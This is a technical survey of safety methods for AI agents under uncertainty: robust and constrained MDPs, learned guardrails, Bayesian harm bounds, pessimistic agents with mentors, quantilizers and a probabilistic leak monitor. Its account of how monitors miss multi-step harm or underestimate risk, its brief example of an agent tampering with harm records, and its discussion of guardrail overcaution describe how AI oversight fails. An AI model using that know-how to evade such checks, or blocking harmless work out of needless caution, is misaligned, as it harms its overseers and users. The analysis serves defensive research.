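The standard model of sequential decision problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). For an agent that orders stock for a shop, the state is the number of items on the shelves, the action is the size of the order, and the probabilities depend on how many customers come. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, sometimes as a probability for each action.

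If the probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last day. Writing vₜ(s) for the best expected reward from day t onwards,

vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

In practice, people estimate the probabilities from limited data. A robust MDP assumes only that the true probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward under the worst probabilities in that set.

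### Planning for the worst in every state

How hard this problem is depends on the shape of the set. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes two convenient shapes. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the probabilities for each state-action pair can take their worst values independently of the other pairs. In an s-rectangular set, states are independent of each other, but errors for different actions in the same state can share a limit.

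Calculating backwards still works with both shapes, because the computer can look for the worst case one state at a time. The algorithms of Ho and colleagues often take only a logarithmic factor longer than those for an ordinary MDP. For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case reward of a single policy is NP-hard. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow backward calculation without restrictions on the rewards.

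A rectangular model is convenient, but it makes the policy overcautious. If the shop has a 2% chance of a sudden rush each day, a rectangular model that allows a rush on any day also allows one on every day. If the days are independent, the probability of a rush on every one of 100 days is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. The resulting policy is the sequential version of Soyster's full protection.

### A budget of bad days

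*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) brought the uncertainty budget into this setting. Any step may deviate from its normal probabilities and rewards, but at most Γ of them can. Setting Γ = 0 gives the ordinary MDP, and setting Γ to the number of steps gives the rectangular model.

In the version of the problem that they call adaptive, the agent learns after each step whether a deviation occurred. It can then count how many are still possible, and this count, k, becomes part of the state. Let q₀(a, k) be the expected reward from now on if the agent takes action a and the step is normal. Let q₁(a, k − 1) be the lowest expected reward if the step deviates, which uses up one deviation. Then

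vₜ(s, k) = maxₐ min { q₀(a, k), q₁(a, k − 1) },

and when k = 0 only q₀ remains. The computer works backwards as before, once for each k from 0 to Γ, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the budget.

Suppose a bold action earns 10 on a normal day and loses 10 on a bad day, while a careful action earns 6 on either. A fully protected agent, which allows for every day being bad, is always careful. An agent with a budget of one allows for at most one bad day. With ten days left, being bold throughout guarantees 80 and being careful throughout guarantees only 60, so this agent can be bold. With four days left, being bold guarantees 20 and being careful 24, so it is careful. If the bad day then comes, the agent knows that the budget is used up and is bold from then on.

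Mannor and colleagues also show how large Γ has to be. If deviations are independent and their expected number is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

The shop expects two rushes in 100 days. For 95% confidence the formula gives 6.6, so a budget of 6 is enough, and an exact binomial calculation gives 5. Both are far below the 100 rushes that the rectangular model allows. As with the bounds for linear programs, this reduction depends on the rushes being independent. Rushes clustered in one holiday season could easily exceed the budget.

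Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop with room for 20 items and an average of ten customers a day. On a rush day, 20 customers came at once. They simulated 100 days of trading 100,000 times. When the budget Γ was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as one optimized with the rushes taken into account. Policies that ignored rushes or planned for one every day did worse. A budget equal to the expected number of rushes is too small for a 95% guarantee, so the budget that earns the most on average may not give the desired protection.

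The agent also has to recognize a deviation when it happens, which is easy for a storm or a market crash. When a bad outcome could be ordinary bad luck, Mannor and colleagues suggest counting every very unlikely event as a deviation and increasing the budget by one or two. An agent cannot keep this count if it never notices that it has been working from an outdated file.

### What becomes hard to compute

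Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent cannot see deviations and the deviating states are fixed in advance, even when the uncertainty in each state is only a line between two points. The problem is tractable if the transition probabilities are certain and only the rewards can deviate.

That tractable case relies on policies that choose at random. Suppose an agent can send a delivery through either of two warehouses, and one of them may fail. A fixed choice guarantees nothing, because the chosen warehouse may be the one that fails. A coin toss gives at least a 50% chance of delivery, as long as the failure does not depend on the coin. But random choices are unwelcome in many safety-critical jobs. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives the examples of doctors,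 who could hardly choose between treatments at random, and self-driving cars, which pedestrians need to be able to predict.

Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two periods and a single reward that can deviate. With more periods and a larger budget, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best worst-case reward, unless P = NP. When transition probabilities can deviate too, deciding whether any policy guarantees a reward above zero is NP-hard even with a budget of two.

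These results concern the hardest problems of each kind. For the two-period case with one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees a little under a fifth of the best worst-case reward. On 93 test problems, it always achieved at least 91%. In simple cases, a designer who insists on a predictable agent may therefore lose little to the limits of computation. Giving up randomness causes a separate loss, which in the warehouse example is the whole guarantee.

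### Errors with common causes

A budget limits how many things go wrong but does not describe which of them go wrong together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model the connection directly, much as Bertsimas and Sim did with common sources of error. They write the transition probabilities for each state and action as a mixture of a few factors:

p(· | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ.

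Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain probability distribution over the next state, while the mixing weights uᵢ are known. Each factor may take its worst value independently of the others, but that value then applies in every state that uses the factor. In medicine, for example, a patient's genetics can influence a disease at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy arbitrarily close to the best, and that there is always a deterministic best policy.

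They compared this with state-by-state (s-rectangular) protection on two small problems, repairing a machine and choosing a drug dose. The table gives results when each estimated probability can be off by up to 0.09. Rewards are scaled so that 100 is the reward of the ordinary best policy when the estimates are exactly right.

| Protection | Machine, exact estimates | Machine, random errors | Drug dose, exact estimates | Drug dose, random errors |
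|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 100 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 73.8 |
| State by state | 97.8 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 64.9 |

The random errors were not limited to the factor structure, so the factor policy did better on average even where its assumption failed. But these averages do not measure worst-case performance. In the machine problem, the factor policy was identical to the ordinary policy, so ignoring the uncertainty worked better there than protecting against it state by state.

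A less cautious policy can also offer a worse tradeoff. In the drug problem, the factor policy gave up 7.1 points under exact estimates and raised its worst case by only 0.9, from 35.6 to 36.6. The state-by-state policy gave up 10.4 points and raised its worst case, measured over its own uncertainty set, by 7.2. Someone who believed the factor model might reasonably decline the protection.

### A limit on expected cost and its price

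So far, the agent has had one score to maximize. A constrained MDP adds a second score for harm. If c(s, a) is the safety cost of an action, such as 1 for a leaked secret, the problem is to

maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d.

*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) describes how to solve this as a linear program. The unknowns are ρ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Expected reward is then Σ ρ(s, a)r(s, a) and expected cost is Σ ρ(s, a)c(s, a), both linear in ρ. Further constraints make the expected number of visits to each state equal the expected number of arrivals there. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in that state, so it may have to randomize.

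The limit also has a price. An algorithm can replace it with a charge λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

reward − λ(cost − d).

At the optimum, λ is the reward lost for each unit that d is tightened, like the shadow price in a linear program. Suppose an office agent can answer each supplier with a contract, for a reward of 90 and a 10% risk of a leak, or with a public summary, for a reward of 70 and no risk. If the expected leak rate may be at most 4%, the best policy sends the contract 40% of the time and earns an average reward of 78. Lowering the limit by one percentage point lowers the average reward by 2, so λ is 2 per point.

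Because the agent can mix policies in this way, the best reward never jumps as the limit changes, unlike the portfolio return in the previous section. Each time the limit is tightened by the same amount, the best reward falls by at least as much as it did the time before.

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so it does not make each run safe. In the same example, the average risk is 4%, but four emails in ten carry a risk of 10%.

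### The price of a robust deadline for robots

Chow and colleagues put an uncertainty budget into such a constraint. In their simulation, a robot crosses a building to reach a target, and it is more likely to break down on the way if it travels faster. The policy maximizes the chance of arrival while keeping the expected duration below a deadline. Each stretch may take up to 50% longer than planned, and the budget Γ limits the sum of the possible delays over all combinations of place and action. Allowing for these delays protects the deadline but lowers the robot's chance of arriving.

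| Γ, as a share of the largest possible total delay | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.5% | 88.5% |
| 1% | 82.3% |
| 2.5% | 74.6% |
| 25% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss comes from the first 1% of the total. The total counts delays on every possible route at every possible speed, but the robot uses only a few of these combinations. A small share of the total is therefore enough to delay its whole route by the maximum, and beyond that a larger Γ changes nothing. This makes 1% much heavier protection than a designer might assume. A budget for an AI agent would have the same problem if it counted every tool call the agent could make.

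Chow and colleagues also varied the deadline under full protection. The chance of arrival was 53.6% for a deadline of 175 time units, 73.2% for 237 and 91.7% for 299. Each extra unit of time therefore raised the chance of arrival by about 0.32 percentage points over the first interval and 0.30 over the second. These rates are rough estimates of λ, and the estimate was higher where the deadline was tighter, as expected from the theory.

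With the deadline of 175 units, every robot that arrived was late, taking 200 units. The average duration was still only 115 because the clock stopped when a robot broke down, and nearly half of them did. A constraint on expected duration can therefore favor policies that fail early.

A team can recover some of the lost performance by planning better under the same constraint. To cover all targets by this deadline with at least 80% probability, Chow and colleagues needed 118 robots when they assigned targets at random and 69 when they optimized the assignment.

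### Learning under a cost limit

When there are too many states for a linear program, researchers train policies by trial and error. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, an early collection of simulated robot tasks that record reward and safety cost separately. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods in the paper and still a common baseline, raises λ during training while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

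In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make such methods more robust. During training, their method disturbs the state at ten noise levels, estimates future reward and cost at each level, and combines the estimates using learned weights that emphasise bad outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to solving a robust constrained MDP. The table shows results for a simulated quadrotor drone following a path with noisy sensors. CUP is another safe-learning method, and RAMU is an earlier robust one.

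| Method | Average return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 218 | 48% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with Fuz-RL | 200 | 28% |
| RAMU | 176 | 5% |
| CUP with Fuz-RL | 175 | 4% |
| CUP | 151 | 4% |

The first four rows form a rough safety-performance frontier, along which return falls by about a fifth as violations drop from 48% to 4%. Plain CUP is below this frontier. Fuz-RL added 24 points to CUP's return at the same violation rate, so safety did not require that part of CUP's loss.

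Wan and colleagues tested Fuz-RL on four tasks, with three kinds of disturbance and three base methods. Adding Fuz-RL to the base method raised the average return without raising the violation rate in 29 of the 36 comparisons, though many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The averages come from tests with disturbances of varying strength, so they do not isolate how much robustness reduces return when there is no disturbance. Even the safest policies in the table broke the constraint 4% of the time.

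### Safe sets and the filters built on them

A safety filter checks each action instead of limiting an average cost. To find the maximal safe set, from which the agent can still avoid failure, *From Refusal to Recovery* uses a margin ℓ(s), the distance from state s to failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

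V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(sₜ).

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set.

An experiment in *From Refusal to Recovery* shows why looking ahead matters. A shopping agent has a cart of seven items worth $469.89 and must bring the total to $50 or less by removing at most five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a guardrail that judged one step at a time would have had no grounds to block any of them. But after the third removal, the lowest total the agent could still reach was $50.99. It had left the safe set with two removals left, and it finished at $118.98.

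Because the maximal safe set is hard to compute, engineers often certify a smaller one. They choose a backup manoeuvre and prove that it keeps the system safe from every state in the smaller set. Some states outside that set are also safe, and the system loses capability by avoiding them. For example, suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s², but its engineers can prove only 4 m/s². If the car can see 40 metres ahead, it could safely travel at 20 m/s, but the certificate limits it to 17.9 m/s, which is 11% slower.

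The guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* has no such certificate. It is a small language model that learned from simulated outcomes to recognize danger and choose a safe alternative. In a driving simulation, working only from a text description of the road, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a near-ideal filter with access to the true state. The 7.9-point gap reflects both missing information and imperfect learning. Excess caution explains little of it, because the guardrail wrongly refused about 1% of the actions after which the car could still have stayed safe. It caught 56% of the dangerous actions. Certifying it would mean shrinking the set it treats as safe, and the experiment does not measure how much capability that would sacrifice.

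The guardrail that learned detection and recovery together showed its main advantage when it supervised other language-model agents driving a simulated car, where it had the highest success rate with all three agents. A comparison guardrail stopped the car when it detected danger. This gave the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before the crash, but no more successful trips than having no guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the comparison guardrail had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover.

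Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested a guardrail on desktop tasks that explains each rejection and lets the agent try again, an approach between refusing and steering. Retrying works on a desktop because the files usually don't change while the agent chooses another action, but a car keeps moving, so its guardrail needs a safe action ready immediately.

In the shopping task, the steering guardrail kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the larger unguarded model. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model with no special training for the task, also kept seven within budget. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but the tie suggests a capable agent may need less help with familiar constraints.

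Steering is harder when the guardrail can only give advice. In another driving test, a language model played a human driver. The guardrail received the correct action in its prompt and had to persuade the driver to take it. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

The steering guardrail learned from simulators that reliably showed when harm had occurred. *From Refusal to Recovery* names this as a limitation, because many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator. A crash or an overspent budget is easy to recognize, but an agent that sends a badly judged email may never see the resulting harm.

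## Harm bounds for agents that do not know which theory of the world is true

Robust planning starts from a set of possible prices or probabilities chosen in advance. The designers of an agent in a new job may have no such set. They can list many theories of how the world works, each with its own forecast of which actions cause harm, but they don't know which theory is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that works out the set from the agent's data, with a single number that adjusts the guardrail's caution.

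### A cutoff for plausible theories

A theory here is a complete set of probabilities for what the agent might observe and for whether an action causes harm. Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and the weights add up to 1. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to those data, then rescales:

P(i | data) ∝ P(i) × Pᵢ(data).

The result is the theory's posterior weight.

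Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the member who is right. If it always follows the most alarmed member, it never understates the risk, but one far-fetched theory can block every action. Their guardrail therefore considers only the plausible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The harm bound is the highest harm probability under any of the remaining theories, and the guardrail rejects the action if this bound exceeds a threshold C.

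Suppose the office agent plans to email a redacted contract, and C is 5%. Four theories have posterior weights of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the chance of a leak under each is 1%, 4%, 20% and 60%, respectively. These numbers are invented.

| Cutoff α | Theories kept | Harm bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% | Allow |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4% | Allow |
| 0.1 | 3 | 20% | Reject |
| 0.04 | 4 | 60% | Reject |

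A lower α makes the guardrail more cautious. The weighted average of the four forecasts is 6.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would reject the email, while one with α = 0.2 would allow it. Averaging can be stricter than taking the worst plausible theory because the average also counts the theories below the cutoff.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

Let i* be the true theory and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

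α < δ P(i*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm bound is never below the true harm probability, at any time and for any action.

The proof follows the weight of the true theory. When the agent observes z, Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by p*(z)/m(z), where p*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the weighted average over all theories. The inverse of the weight, W, is therefore multiplied by m(z)/p*(z). Since z really does occur with probability p*(z), the average multiplier is

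Σ p*(z) × m(z)/p*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,

so W does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and make money on average. Ville's inequality makes this precise: the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

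With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δP(i*), which is above α. In that case the true theory always passes the cutoff, because the combined weight in the cutoff rule is never more than 1. The highest forecast among the theories that pass is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

Unlike the probability bounds for Γ, this argument does not require independent errors, and it holds even if the agent's behavior changes the data it sees. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works without α. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and after enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least the true one. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

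Both results require the true theory to be on the list with some prior weight. The designers cannot calculate the right α because they would need to know the prior weight of a theory they have not identified. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but leaves less weight for each theory. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00000005.

### The exploding bandit

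Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determined the rewards. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both had a one, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and all had the same prior weight. The agent chose partly at random but favored arms with higher expected rewards.

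If a reward exceeded a fixed threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equalled the threshold would make the bandit explode half the time. The design imitates situations in which profit conflicts with safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

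The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at low C; at higher C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with cheating |
| Highest among plausible theories | Depends strongly on α |
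| Theory with the largest weight × harm | About as conservative as the plausible set with low α |

When α was close to zero, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at higher C, so deaths and reward were both low. Reward was probably low partly because an episode ended when no arm was left. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, early deaths became common enough to reduce it.

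With α in the middle of the range, the plausible-set guardrail had no clear advantage in this test over simply averaging over all theories. Sometimes it had less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the opposite. Its advantage is the guarantee, which requires a very low α. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The high values of α that let the agent earn more reward are far outside the guaranteed range.

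The cheating guardrail knows the exact risk of each arm, so it never blocks one that meets the standard. Its deaths at C = 0.1 come from the standard itself. If every step carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

To keep that chance below 5%, C would have to be about 0.2%. A threshold that seems strict for one action can allow a high risk of harm over a whole run, so some researchers bound the risk of entire chains of tool calls instead.

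Bengio and colleagues also checked the bound on an agent that chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or explosions. At larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous arms. A designer who looked only at that rate could approve a guardrail that underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

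### Caution that more data cannot remove

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. They note that even with unlimited data, some simple theories that fit the data may classify harmless actions as harmful.

The guardrail can keep the agent from ruling out such a theory. Suppose a theory is correct except that it predicts a leak whenever the agent sends a contract in a new file format. While the guardrail blocks the new format, the agent never sees evidence against the theory, so the ratio of the theory's weight to the true theory's weight stays constant. If α is low enough to keep the theory in the set, the block can be permanent. If the guardrail instead averaged over all theories, the mistaken theory would matter only in proportion to its weight.

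A designer cannot safely discard every theory that the data fail to test, because keeping some of them guards against real dangers. For example, H might mean under one theory that harm has occurred, and under another that someone has recorded harm. The two theories agree as long as the records are accurate. A low enough α keeps both in the set. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the initial attempt to tamper.

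Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that more computing power would bring estimates closer to the true posterior weights and could therefore tighten the bounds. It would not settle disagreements between theories that the data leave open. To address overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, an idea from earlier work.

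### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent's planning instead of adding a separate guardrail. Their agent collects the most probable theories until they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior weight. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these theories and chooses the policy for which this is highest. With the four weights in the email example, β = 0.8 covers the first two theories and β = 0.97 covers all four.

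A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it needs another way to learn. At any step it can let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. The agent samples one theory of the world and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward is higher than its own worst-case reward plus a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

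Provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy both have prior weight, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, as long as a computer within certain limits could detect it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

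1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the prior weight of a particular theory. That theory matches the truth until E happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before E, no observation can count against it without counting equally against the truth. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

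The designers do not need to describe E or even know that it is dangerous. But the theorem applies equally to harmless and useful events. A theory in which the first use of a new file format ends all reward can be just as hard to refute as one in which the first data leak does. As β approaches 1, the agent avoids more new actions and relies on the mentor to try them first. If w_E is one in a million, 99% confidence requires β of at least 0.99999999.

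Supervised experience can reduce the capability lost to pessimism. Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor chooses the actions for an initial period, the agent can give the true theory much more weight by the time it starts acting on its own. It then needs less pessimism for the same safety guarantee.

The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the actions that the mentor takes. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that at any β the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. Much of the loss from pessimism therefore lies in passing up actions that the mentor never tries.

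These performance results hold only in the limit. The theory gives no finite bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it asks for help, so it could use a lot of human time. Cohen and Hutter explain that regret bounds, which limit the total reward lost while learning, are impossible in general environments because one early mistake can be irreversible. The agent also can't be computed in practice except with very simple sets of theories.

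A newer method, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), makes the handover permanent. Before each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of switching to a trusted policy. If the total reaches a budget d, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the run, which keeps the expected cost within the budget. But a tighter budget can force an earlier handover, and from then on the agent performs only as well as the trusted policy.

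### Quantilizers and trusted behavior

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does not require a theory of how harm happens. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes an incomplete score may choose an action whose harm the score does not measure.

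A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, for example the actions that careful employees take. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction q of D, ranked by the score. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, known or unknown,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

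Suppose employees have 1,000 equally likely ways of answering a supplier, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One answer leaks a secret and does $10,000 of damage, which the score does not include. Choosing at random from all 1,000 has an expected damage of $10. The worst case for the quantilizer is that the leaking answer has the highest score.

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible expected cost |
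|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | $10 |
| 10% | 95 | $100 |
| 1% | 99.5 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% (best answer only) | 100 | $10,000 |

In this example, raising q from 0.1% to 10% lowers performance by 5 points and cuts the highest possible expected cost by 99%. Raising it from 10% to 100% lowers performance by another 45 points and cuts that cost by only $90 more. If one brilliant answer were worth a thousand ordinary ones, the agent would lose about 90% of the available value even at q = 1%, because it would choose that answer only one time in ten. The agent cannot give an answer that the employees would never give, whatever the value of q.

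The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions come from. If the distribution is based on employees who routinely make a harmful mistake, its expected harm is already high, and a small q can multiply it. If high scores always go with high hidden harm, the quantilizer will do badly even when its bound holds.

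Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes three steps separately with q = 10%, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely, which matters if the harm requires all three steps. If the costs of the steps are independent and add up, the factor for each step remains 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

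The factor 1/q is conservative because it allows for the possibility that all the harm comes from the actions the agent prefers. If the employees' actions break a rule 1% of the time and the company accepts 5%, the general bound permits no q below 20%. Data might show that a smaller q would also be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses data in this way, starting with a safe policy and an optimized one. The method caps each action's probability under the optimized policy at a multiple of its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To choose the multiple, it reweights the safe policy's recorded outcomes to estimate the risk of each capped policy. It starts with the most cautious cap and loosens it until any further loosening would push the estimated risk, plus an allowance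 for a bad next outcome, above the tolerance.

The guarantee covers only average risk, like the cost limit in a constrained MDP. It includes a small extra term that depends on how much one data point can change the chosen limit, and it assumes that the kinds of tasks stay the same.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic version of molecular design, in which a language model proposes sequences, some of them infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. With tolerances above 60%, the constraint did not reduce capability, and the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. However, a wasted trial is a mild harm, and few companies would accept such a high tolerance for a more serious one, such as a data leak.

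### LawZero's guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that predicts events without goals of its own and can serve as a guardrail. The guardrail compares the probability of harm, p, if the system gives an answer with the probability if it gives none. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold.

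The predictor approximates the average over all theories instead of the worst plausible one. This avoids a search for the most alarming theory, but it also changes the guarantee. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define safety relative to what the data and prior support, so the predictor can miss a danger if both give it too little weight. Their main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way.

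Measuring risk in log-odds can make a guardrail overcautious. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, and one that raises it from 0.001% to 0.002% adds about 0.69. A threshold of 0.6 would block both, although the second increases the probability of harm by only a thousandth as much. The paper sets a floor below which differences in probability do not count, so the choice of floor affects how many nearly harmless answers the guardrail withholds.

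Small increases can also add up. If fifty answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow about 148-fold, for example from 0.01% to 1.5%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing it among the answers, either equally or through a running budget. An equal division would leave the share of every harmless answer unused, while a running budget could keep it for later answers. They leave the details to future work, along with cases in which giving no answer is itself dangerous.

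LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" for the predictor, whose training rewards the same honesty that makes it safe. A guardrail that relies on an honest but uncertain predictor can still block harmless actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also describe a tradeoff in setting the deployment limit. A lower limit allows less remaining risk, but more of the predictors that training could produce then count as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's bound. Nobody can compute the quantities in that bound directly, so designers cannot determine from the theorem where to set the limit.

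## Worst-case risk bounds tested on recorded agent runs

Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the risk of a whole chain of actions. Before an agent sends a file, their monitor traces where the contents came from and computes the highest probability of a leak consistent with the available information. They tested it on several hundred recorded runs. Such tests are rare, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, includes only one study that treats agent safety in terms of probabilities.

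### From commands to a graph of facts

In the example from the paper's first section, the agent redacts file A, merges the output with file B, copies the merged file and tries to send the copy to a supplier. The monitor holds back the last command until it has worked out how likely the copy is to contain confidential data.

It starts with base facts, each with a probability. Here a classifier gives a 90% probability that A is sensitive and a 20% probability that B is, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Each command then adds a rule that links its output to its inputs. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file is sensitive if either input is, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.

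Solko-Breslin and colleagues write these rules in Datalog, a programming language that derives new facts from given ones. The result is a graph that leads from the base facts to the file the agent wants to send. That file is sensitive if

(A is sensitive and the redaction fails) or B is sensitive.

Simpler monitors immediately turn each probability into a yes or no, which loses information. In another example from the paper, a request to an outside service draws on two messages, one with a 45% chance of referring to company secrets and the other with a 25% chance. A monitor that counts a message as secret only above 50% treats both as harmless. But the chance that at least one refers to a secret is 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not.

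A base probability can also be a range. To find the upper end for a tool, engineers can test it on documents with known answers and calculate a confidence limit. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 100 tests, its failure rate is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence. The monitor then uses 3.0% as the upper end even if the tool is perfect, so running fewer tests makes the monitor more conservative.

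### The worst joint distribution

The three probabilities do not determine the risk of a leak, because they leave open how often the facts are true together. Three true-or-false facts have eight possible combinations. The monitor assigns a probability to each combination so that they add up to 1, match the 90%, 20% and 10%, and give the highest possible total to the combinations with a leak. This is a linear program. One solution uses four of the eight combinations:

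| A sensitive | B sensitive | Redaction fails | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 10% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 60% | No |
| No | No | No | 10% | No |

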